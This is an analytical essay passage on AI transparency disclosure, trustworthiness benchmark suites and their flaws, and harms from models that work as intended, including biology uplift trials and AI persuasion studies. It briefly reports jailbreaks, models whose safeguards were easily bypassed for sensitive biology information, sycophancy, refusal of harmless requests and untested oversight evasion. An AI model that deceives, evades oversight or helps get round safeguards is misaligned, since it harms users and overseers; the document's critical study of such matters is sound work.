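The Transparency chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply with the documentation duties. Signing the Code is voluntary. The chapter's standard form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Signatories agree to keep the form up to date, keep old versions for ten years, answer requests for information and protect the records from tampering. The form includes the tasks the model is intended to perform, which brings intended purpose back into the rules for models, though providers can describe these tasks broadly. The AI Office has separate powers to request information. Most of the content is shared only with regulators and customers, since the Code only encourages providers to consider publishing it.

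### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023, is the most systematic record of what the public can learn about these models. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the computing power used for training. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), assessed 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

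Changes in the scoring may explain part of the decline. The team rewrote the indicators, assessed several companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators harder to meet. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only two. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

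| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better than those that sell to consumers, presumably because business customers ask more questions before they buy. The companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. None of them adequately disclosed how much the benchmark questions overlapped with the training data, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

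Companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more on topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, because the scores date from its first months and companies that are already more open may be more willing to sign. Mistral signed and is in the bottom group, while Meta refused and is in the middle. A company could also comply fully with Article 53 and still score badly, because the Index counts only public information.

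### Whether disclosure can replace explanation

Even if a company had a perfect score, the loan applicant would still not know why the chatbot advised against the loan, because nearly all the indicators concern the company or the model as a whole rather than a particular output. The closest to an exception is "Intermediate tokens", which measures whether users can see the text a model generates before its answer. A company earns the point by showing the chain of thought, even if it does not reflect how the model reached the answer. A developer could publish all its training data, its code and the model itself without anyone being able to explain the chatbot's advice.

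A defender of disclosure could reply that people rely on many things without an explanation for each result. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they knew what it did to patients. NIST makes the related point that a transparent AI system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but it is difficult to find out whether an opaque one is. On this view, disclosure is valuable because it lets outsiders test a model properly. From it, they learn which version they are testing, which data to avoid in their tests and which uses the developer has already examined.

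The reply works for a bank deciding whether to use the chatbot at all. It works less well for the applicant, who, unlike a patient taking aspirin, is contesting a decision. She wants to know whether the bank made a mistake about her and what she could change, and she cannot learn either from an error rate for all applicants. The bank could partly answer her by running her file many times with and without the missed payment and comparing how often the chatbot advises refusal. This requires no access to the network, but it works only because the bank has fixed what the chatbot is used for and reduced three paragraphs of text to a yes or a no.

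Where the law or its customers demand reasons, the bank has the simpler option of using the language model only to extract the years of employment, the missed payments and the debts from the documents, and leaving the decision to the formula. An officer can check the extracted figures against the file, and the applicant gets the same explanation as before. The bank gives up whatever the model might have noticed beyond those three items. The work of a general chatbot that answers open questions can't be divided this way, and its users have only its stated reasons, its written reasoning where the provider shows it, and the provider's documentation.

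## Test suites that score language models against the property lists

Since 2023, researchers have turned the property lists into benchmark suites that give a model a separate score for each property, such as fairness or privacy, and often an overall score. With these suites, researchers assess a model on a set of questions instead of on its fitness for an intended purpose.

### From lists to scores

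One of the first suites, DecodingTrust, appeared in 2023 and tested OpenAI's GPT models in eight areas, including toxicity, stereotypes, robustness, privacy and fairness. TrustLLM followed in 2024 and tested 16 open and closed models. Its framework has eight dimensions, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), but its benchmark covers only six. The benchmark leaves out transparency and accountability, presumably because they depend on what a company discloses and who answers for the model, which can't be measured by asking the model questions. *TrustLDM* (2026) adds that fixed question sets like these can leak into training data and let developers manipulate the rankings.

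*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents TrustGen, which is meant to avoid leaks by generating new questions. One module gathers raw material, for example by sending an agent to browse the web. A second turns the material into test cases, and a third varies the wording and format so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. However, scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the new questions may be easier. To check whether a new model is better than last year's, the tester has to run the old model on the new questions.

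TrustGen keeps TrustLLM's six tested dimensions and adds a seventh, advanced AI risk. Huang and colleagues scored 19 language models on all seven, each out of 100. They also scored eight image generators and ten models that take both images and text, on fewer dimensions. Five of the language models show the pattern (scores rounded to one decimal place):

| Model | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness | Ethics | Advanced AI risk | Average |
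|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 65.5 | 96.1 | 78.9 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 69.5 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 93.7 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 99.0 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0 | 88.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 74.9 | 90.6 | 79.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 68.2 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 98.4 | 79.3 | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 99.4 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 78.6 |

The 19 models' average scores range from 74.93 (Claude 3 Haiku) to 82.75 (o1-mini). Huang and colleagues conclude that the gap between the most advanced models has narrowed and that open models can match closed ones. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, averaged 82.41. They also warn that a model with a high score may not be trustworthy in every context.

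For 16 of the 19 models, the privacy score equals the fairness score to two decimal places, almost certainly because of a copying error in one of the columns. The averages therefore count the same number twice. Without the privacy column, GPT-4o has the highest average and o1-mini drops from first to sixth.

### From a legal principle to a benchmark

COMPL-AI starts from the AI Act instead of a list that researchers drew up. Developers at ETH Zurich, the company LatticeFlow AI and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built it to turn the Act's broad language into something measurable. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) begins with the principles in Recital 27, which derive from the HLEG guidelines. It uses six of the seven, leaving out accountability because the recital does not define it.

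One principle, technical robustness and safety, shows how the method works:

1. The researchers look for articles of the Act that make the principle concrete. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk.
2. They restate these duties as technical requirements that apply to a language model, here "robustness and predictability" and "cyberattack resilience".
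3. They attach benchmarks to each requirement. For robustness, one test repeats questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with spelling errors, dialect or paraphrases. For cyberattacks, they use prompts that try to make the model break its instructions.
4. They convert every result to a scale from 0 to 1 and take a plain average at each level, because the Act does not rank its requirements.

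GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 on robustness and 0.77 on cyberattack resilience, which gives 0.83 for the principle that covers both. It scored 1.00 for privacy, 0.71 for transparency, 0.68 for fairness and 0.98 for societal well-being. Its overall score, the average of the five principles, was 0.84, the highest of the 12 models tested. The lowest was 0.72.

Only five principles have scores because Guldimann and colleagues found that human agency and oversight imposes no technical requirement on the model itself. They treat it as a matter for society and for the finished system. Several other requirements had no usable test either:

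| Requirement | Outcome in COMPL-AI |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility | No clear definition and no benchmark |
| Explainability | No adequate tool for explaining a language model's output or measuring how well it is explained |
| Suitability of training data | A test exists, but the researchers had no access to the data |
| Traceability of generated text | Every model scored 0, because none came with a built-in watermark |
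| Protection of personal data | Every model scored 1, because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them |

The traceability and personal data tests give every model the same score, so they can't show which model is better, yet their scores still count toward the averages. In place of interpretability, the researchers tested calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. Calibration is useful to measure, but a well-calibrated model can still be opaque.

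COMPL-AI's transparency score uses a model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and coding to represent the duty to inform customers of the model's capabilities and limitations. A model that improves at coding therefore gets a higher transparency score, even if its provider publishes nothing.

*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) summarises the COMPL-AI results as showing that no model fully complied with the EU AI Act. The benchmark scores alone cannot establish this, since the Act sets no pass mark for any of the tests. Guldimann and colleagues, who developed COMPL-AI, base the conclusion mainly on missing watermarks and on how little providers reported about training. They also state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software.

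### Counting questions about systemic risk

A suite can score only what its questions cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many questions in well-known benchmarks bear on the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The researchers reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that these companies use, including MMLU and the bias test BBQ. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

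The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that developers should consider, such as offensive cyber capabilities or a tendency to hallucinate. Human experts labelled each question in a sample of 597 with the capabilities and propensities it tests. Prandi and colleagues then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and had the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The team also assigned the labels to the Code's four risks, because the Code does not include such a mapping.

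| Risk | Labels counted | Share of 194,955 | Labels that name the risk's central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

The sums are correct, but the percentages are only approximately shares of questions, because one question can carry several labels. The 194,955 questions carry about 213,000 labels in all. The lawlessness labels count towards both cyber offence and the weapons category. Two tables in the paper also give slightly different totals for some labels, such as 104,640 and 106,680 for hallucination, but the differences are too small to matter.

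The mapping matters much more. Prandi and colleagues conclude that developers are well equipped to measure risks such as misinformation and stereotyping, which they count under manipulation. But the 88.2% consists mostly of questions about facts and social bias. The method counts a wrong answer to an MMLU question as a hallucination, and it counts hallucination as part of manipulation. Only 642 labels, about 0.3% of the questions, concern manipulation directly. The weapons figure also looks inflated. More than half of it comes from 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam that the labelling model tagged as testing a tendency towards harmful use. It is hard to see why three quarters of an academic exam would test that.

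For loss of control, 813 of the 844 labels are "misalignment", and most of these questions come from MMLU's philosophy exams. They test whether a model knows ethical theories, not whether it acts on them. The other 31 labels cover autonomy, self-reasoning and power-seeking. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research. COMPL-AI could not translate human oversight into a test of the model either.

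These zeros would hold despite a fair amount of labelling error, but they cover only six question-and-answer benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations, which are often confidential. Their list of benchmarks in developers' documents includes SecureBio, which is named after a biosecurity organisation and was used by both OpenAI and Anthropic. They left it out of the count, along with SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. Newer public tests have begun to fill the gap. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures agents' propensities in areas that include self-proliferation, and *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembles 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including loss of control.

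### Safety scores and general capability

Even on the properties that the suites do cover, such as truthfulness or robustness, a high score may reflect little more than a model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which is negative when more capable models do worse. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

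| Property | Tests on which more capable models did clearly better | Tests on which they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions (0.81) | None tested |
| Ethics | ETHICS, on recognising moral norms (0.82) | Sycophancy, or echoing the user's opinion (−0.67); MACHIAVELLI, on conduct in text games (−0.50) |
| Fairness | BBQ questions with enough information to answer (0.77) | BBQ questions without it (−0.37); Discrim-Eval, on decisions about people (0.33) |
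| Robustness | ANLI, on deliberately tricky language questions (0.82) | Three kinds of jailbreak, prompts that try to defeat a model's safeguards (−0.28 to −0.43) |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Whether a property improves with capability often depends on which test is used to measure it, as the rows for ethics, fairness and robustness show. Knowledge of ethics improved with capability, but resistance to sycophancy got worse. Scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks on which less knowledge earns a higher score, had correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88.

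The choice of formula can determine whether a calibration score also rewards accuracy. A model that assigns 60% confidence to each answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that assigns 95% and is right 95% of the time. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it is 0.24 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, where lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

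A test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, a buyer who wants a truthful model still gets one, but the developer cannot cite the score as evidence that its safety work succeeded. The correlations may be lower among today's leading models, because the sample ranged from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range of ability makes strong correlations easier to find.

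TrustGen's averages loosely fit the pattern. Its language models include six pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the larger scored higher in five. *PropensityBench*, however, found only a weak correlation between how highly users rate models and the models' propensity for harmful action, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models, was among the worst. This agrees with the distinction Ren and colleagues tentatively draw between what a model knows about ethics and how it tends to behave. A suite made up mostly of exam questions will measure what a model knows about ethics.

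### What an average hides

Different safety tests rank models in different orders, which suggests that trustworthiness is not a single quantity. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between the benchmarks it audited for AI agents. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, rankings agreed across tests with the same capability label but not across tests with the same safety label. This doesn't necessarily mean that the safety tests are bad, because "safety" may cover several separate things.

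*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that they measure three distinct abilities. Scores on two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were closely correlated (0.89), but both had correlations of about −0.7 with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones. When a suite adds these scores together, a cautious model and a permissive one can receive the same total.

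*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that any average can hide a failure in this way. Suppose model A scores a perfect 1 on every property except one, where it scores zero, and model B gets the same moderate score on every property. If the failed property has weight w, A's average is 1 − w, so A ranks above B whenever B's score is lower than that. With TrustGen's seven equally weighted dimensions, a model that scored 100 on six and zero on privacy would average 85.7 and rank first in the table.

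The gaps between actual models are smaller but still large. GLM-4-Plus and QwQ-32B have average scores 0.3 points apart, but their scores on advanced AI risk are 32 points apart. *aiXamine* (2026), another suite, reports that the overall scores of its top 20 models lie within 8.4 points, and that changing the weights to suit a deployment's priorities moves some models by up to 13 places in the ranking.

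As with the split coding benchmark, regrouping the tests can reverse a ranking. Yi-34B beats Mixtral 8x7B (0.75 to 0.74) when COMPL-AI averages over principles, but Mixtral beats Yi (0.69 to 0.68) when it averages over the technical requirements under those principles. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) observes that calling a model the best means little unless someone states how much robustness they would trade for fairness.

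### Comparing models with imperfect tests

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still find the suites useful. A buyer has to choose a model, and comparing twelve of them on the same questions is better than relying on the developers' own claims. The preferences paper adds that people cannot weigh more than three or four conflicting properties in their heads, so they need some way of combining scores. Guldimann and colleagues intend COMPL-AI to show developers where their models are weak, not to rank them.

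This defence is strongest where independent tests of the same property agree. The two refusal tests correlated at 0.89, so a buyer who sees one model outscore another on both has good reason to believe that it refuses harmful requests more reliably. Bias tests often rank the same models differently, so their scores are much weaker evidence that one model is less biased than another.

The remedy given with the proof about averages is to set a minimum for each critical property and use the combined score only to rank the models that pass. Suppose a company needs a chatbot that never claims to be human. COMPL-AI tests each model on this with 74 questions, some of them misleading. Yi-34B answered 36% correctly and Mistral 7B 99%, yet Yi has the higher overall score, 0.75 against 0.72. A minimum of 95% would remove Yi and leave six of the twelve models. The publisher of a general suite can report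 these results, but only the company can decide whether 36% disqualifies a model.

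## Harm from models that work as intended

A model can meet every minimum in a trustworthiness suite and still do harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write to a researcher who studies phishing, proposing a joint project and including a link to the details. The chatbot writes a polite, specific, error-free email. This is ordinary office work if the link leads to a real project, but a phishing attack if it leads to a page that steals passwords, even though the chatbot has done the same thing in both cases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reproduces an AI-generated email much like this one.

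### Harm without failure

Harm without failure meets three conditions:

- The model is valid, reliable, secure and unbiased for the task.
- It does what its user asks.
- Somebody comes to harm as a result, whether or not the user meant it.

The CV classifier that missed suitable women also does harm, but it fails the first condition because the harm comes from a malfunction. Attacks on a model fall outside the definition too. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware has defeated its security, and so has a thief who copies its files. Harm without failure occurs only when the model doesn't malfunction and nobody has to defeat its security, either because the developer set no limit on harmful requests or because the request looked innocent, like the email.

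*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief from a Berlin think tank, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups, much as Bengio and colleagues do.

| Does it need a failure? | Bengio and colleagues | Maham and Küspert |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Malfunctions: unreliable output, loss of control | Unreliability: discrimination, misinformation and privacy violations, accidents |
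| No | Malicious use: fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Misuse: cyber crime, biosecurity threats, politically motivated misuse |
| No | Systemic risks: effects on jobs and on human autonomy | Systemic risks: concentrated economic power, uniform values, changes too fast for society to adapt |

Most of the harms in the last two rows involve no failure, except for misuse that starts with a jailbreak or a theft. Both works warn that their categories overlap. For example, an unreliable model can make disinformation easier to spread, which is both a malfunction and misuse.

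Maham and Küspert conclude that misuse and systemic risks remain even if a model is "entirely trustworthy and reliable". They count transparency and controllability among the key features of trustworthiness, so they use the word much as the property lists do.

### The argument that better properties raise the risk

A stronger claim is that making a model more trustworthy in the listed sense can make this kind of harm worse. The argument has three steps:

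- Most of the listed properties describe the absence of a failure, such as a wrong answer, a breakdown or a biased decision.
- A person with a harmful aim also wants the model to work.
- So removing failures helps that person along with everyone else.

The more accurately a voice-cloning model reproduces a person's voice, the more useful it is to a fraudster who phones that person's parents for money. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

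Reliability matters most when a task has many steps. Suppose a harmful project requires ten correct steps, the user cannot spot mistakes, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. The project then succeeds in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, the project succeeds in about 90% of attempts. A developer would report this improvement as a gain of nine percentage points, although it makes the harmful project about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

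Other properties can have the same effect. A developer who makes a model work as well in Kyrgyz as in English helps both fraudsters and students who speak Kyrgyz. A clear explanation of each step can teach a novice what to do next. A provider that protects privacy by not storing conversations cannot search them later for signs of misuse.

Transparency, by contrast, doesn't help the wrongdoer, but it often does little to stop the harm. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, warning labels raised people's success at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. Nonconsensual sexual images do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

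The argument shows only that better properties *can* raise the risk. They do so if the model's failures were holding wrongdoers back, safeguards improve more slowly than the model, and defenders gain less than wrongdoers from the same improvement. Whether these conditions hold varies between cyber offence, biology and persuasion.

### Cyber offence

Finding a flaw in software is the same task whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI. An agent that found all the vulnerabilities would score higher on validity and be more useful to both defenders and attackers.

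The condition about defenders is the doubtful one here. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. A software company can scan its code before release and fix what it finds, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Competition scores measure an ability that both sides share, and security reports show that attackers use it, but neither shows how many more attacks succeed.

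### Biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Their randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

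The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

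This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

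In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct no more often. The models' inaccuracy limited how much they helped with this task, as the argument about failures predicts, and a more accurate model would presumably have helped more.

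Accuracy was not the only obstacle, though, because better text answers will not give beginners the manual skill they need. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners answered difficult questions and solved design problems relevant to biosecurity, sometimes over many hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the question sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and beginners with models beat the experts on three of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information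 despite the models' safeguards.

The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks. The models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them. Part of the fourfold gain may therefore reflect the models' own ability to answer questions, since a person can copy their answers without learning anything. Together, the two studies suggest that models from 2025 supplied much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill.

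Newer models may change both results, and many experts expect the risk to grow. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 consensus statement in which specialists warn that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, though this is their judgement rather than a measurement. Hong and colleagues say that their trial does not estimate the worst case.

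### Persuasion

The evidence of a powerful effect is strongest for persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unpolitical. The effect is the shift in agreement compared with that group:

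| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

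The models persuaded people because the researchers told them to, so none of this involved a malfunction. The donation experiment also shows that the ability to persuade is not harmful in itself, since it could serve a charity, an extremist party or a swindler. Ethicists often distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by asking whether people are aware of the influence and would endorse it, but Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about where the boundary lies.

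Neither property list covers the source of the models' advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

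In this field, better accuracy would probably not make a model much more persuasive. People would be better informed, but the model would sway them just as strongly. The listed properties hardly affect this risk, because neither list includes how much argument a system can deliver in 15 minutes.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a campaign would struggle to hold a voter's attention for 14 minutes. But nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

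### Dual use and the meaning of "safe"

In the lists' defense, the HLEG guidelines do mention dual use, meaning that a technology can serve both good and harmful ends. Under technical robustness and safety, the discussion of security says developers should consider unintended applications, including dual uses, and abuse by malicious actors, and take steps against them. The checklist in the same document asks how far a system could be dual-use and mentions withholding the research or the system as possible precautions. NIST's account of resilience also covers misuse.

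The expert group saw the problem, but its solution, like the AI Act's concept of foreseeable misuse, assumes that the harmful use differs from the intended one. For a general-purpose model, writing an email and finding a software flaw are both intended uses, and the harm comes from what the user does next. The passage also gives no way to measure dual use or to decide at what level a developer should hold a system back.

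Another reply is that "safe" already covers misuse, since NIST's definition rules out endangering life, which a chatbot arguably does when it helps someone make a weapon. Standard definitions in safety engineering support this reading. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. It counts users' actions as risk sources, and neither definition requires the system to fail.

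This reading is reasonable, and it means the vocabulary can cover misuse. But it is hard to reconcile with NIST's view that validity is the base for the other characteristics. If safety includes misuse, a model can become less safe *because* it has become more valid, so a developer has to trade one against the other. Doing this well requires decisions that can't be derived from the word "safe", such as which requests are dangerous and how much help is too much. Developers now make some of these decisions by tying safeguards to particular capabilities.

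Erring on the side of refusal also has drawbacks. A model that will not discuss software flaws cannot help the people who repair them, and Bengio and colleagues note that efforts to prevent manipulation could make AI less useful as a teacher.

Unlike accuracy and bias, safety in this wider sense also depends on how a developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. If it publishes the same model for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards and the company cannot recall the model.

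### Harm from AI that does not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI too readily assume that the systems work. They begin with Michigan's MIDAS software, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud and left one accused man having to file for bankruptcy. They sort such failures into impossible tasks, engineering faults, breakdowns after deployment and false claims about what a product can do. They want regulators to ask whether a system works before asking whether its use is ethical.

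On this view, it makes sense for the property lists to focus on failure. People who worry about all-powerful models may help vendors, since warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it. The laboratory trial gives the objection some support. The models had impressed researchers on biology tests, but beginners who used them completed the core tasks no more often than beginners who did not.

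The objection is about how common each kind of harm is, and it doesn't settle whether models that work as intended cause harm. It also predates ChatGPT. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than the best human persuaders they could recruit, so its abilities were not exaggerated in that case. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on crimes committed with AI-generated content are scarce, partly because victims are embarrassed to come forward, so nobody can say with confidence which kind of harm is larger today. A regulator has reason to check for both, but the lists offer far more guidance on failures.

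### Harms that no single system causes

Models that work as intended can cause harm even when nobody does anything wrong. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ 20 junior writers, and each buys an AI assistant that does the work of two of them. If every company cuts two posts, 2,000 people lose their jobs. If one company had not bought the assistant, 1,998 people would still have lost theirs. An auditor could visit all 1,000 companies and find that every system is accurate, secure and unbiased. A more capable assistant could increase the harm, because if the next version does the work of three writers and each company cuts three posts, 3,000 people lose their jobs.

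Bengio and colleagues call risks of this kind systemic, because they result from widespread deployment across society. The AI Act uses the same term differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The evidence Bengio and colleagues reviewed, all published before December 2025, showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the losses. The harm to the 2,000 writers may therefore not be a harm to society as a whole.

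Of the listed properties, the European requirement of societal well-being comes closest to covering this kind of harm. But it applies to the developer of a single system, who can truthfully say that its product accounts for two jobs at a company its customer chose. Assessing one system at a time also misses the harm from uniform values, which worries Maham and Küspert. One chatbot with a consistent outlook does little harm, but if most people consult the same few models, the range of opinion may narrow.

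The European list includes both accuracy and human oversight, but greater accuracy can weaken oversight because people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Early evidence also suggests that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Most remedies for diffuse harms don't involve changing the model. Maham and Küspert suggest education programmes, redistributive policies and international agreements alongside the AI Act. A government can retrain or compensate the 2,000 writers without showing that any software was faulty.

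## The move to "safe and secure" AI in policy after 2023

In 2023, governments writing about the most capable models began to put "safe" and "secure" in front of "trustworthy", and some later dropped "trustworthy". "Safe" and "secure" were already on NIST's list of characteristics, and one of the seven European requirements already covered safety and security. Governments now treated them as goals in their own right, and "secure" acquired a second meaning.

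### What the three words mean

The clearest definitions come from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of eight voluntary commitments that US AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. It divides the companies' duties under three headings:

- Safety: companies test their products before release, including for biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, let outsiders test them too, and publish the results.
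- Security: companies protect their models against hackers and disloyal employees, and share good practice to prevent misuse and protect national security.
- Trust: companies help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, avoid bias and discrimination, strengthen privacy, shield children from harm, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Trust covers much less here than trustworthiness does in the AI RMF or the HLEG guidelines, because it excludes the companies' duties on safety and security. The division between these categories is also untidy. The safety commitment on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, covers bias and discrimination as well as weapons and models that copy themselves. The duty to report a model's limitations comes under trust, even though buyers need that information to use the model safely.

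"Security" has two meanings in the commitments. The first, close to NIST's, is that the system withstands attack. Companies promise, for example, to protect the unreleased weights of their models, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The second is that the country is protected from what people do with the model. A company can achieve the first without the second, since protecting the weights does not stop a customer from using the model to plan a cyberattack. The first kind of security doesn't guarantee safety either. In a report on NIST's plans for handling AI incidents, MeriTalk points out that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions.

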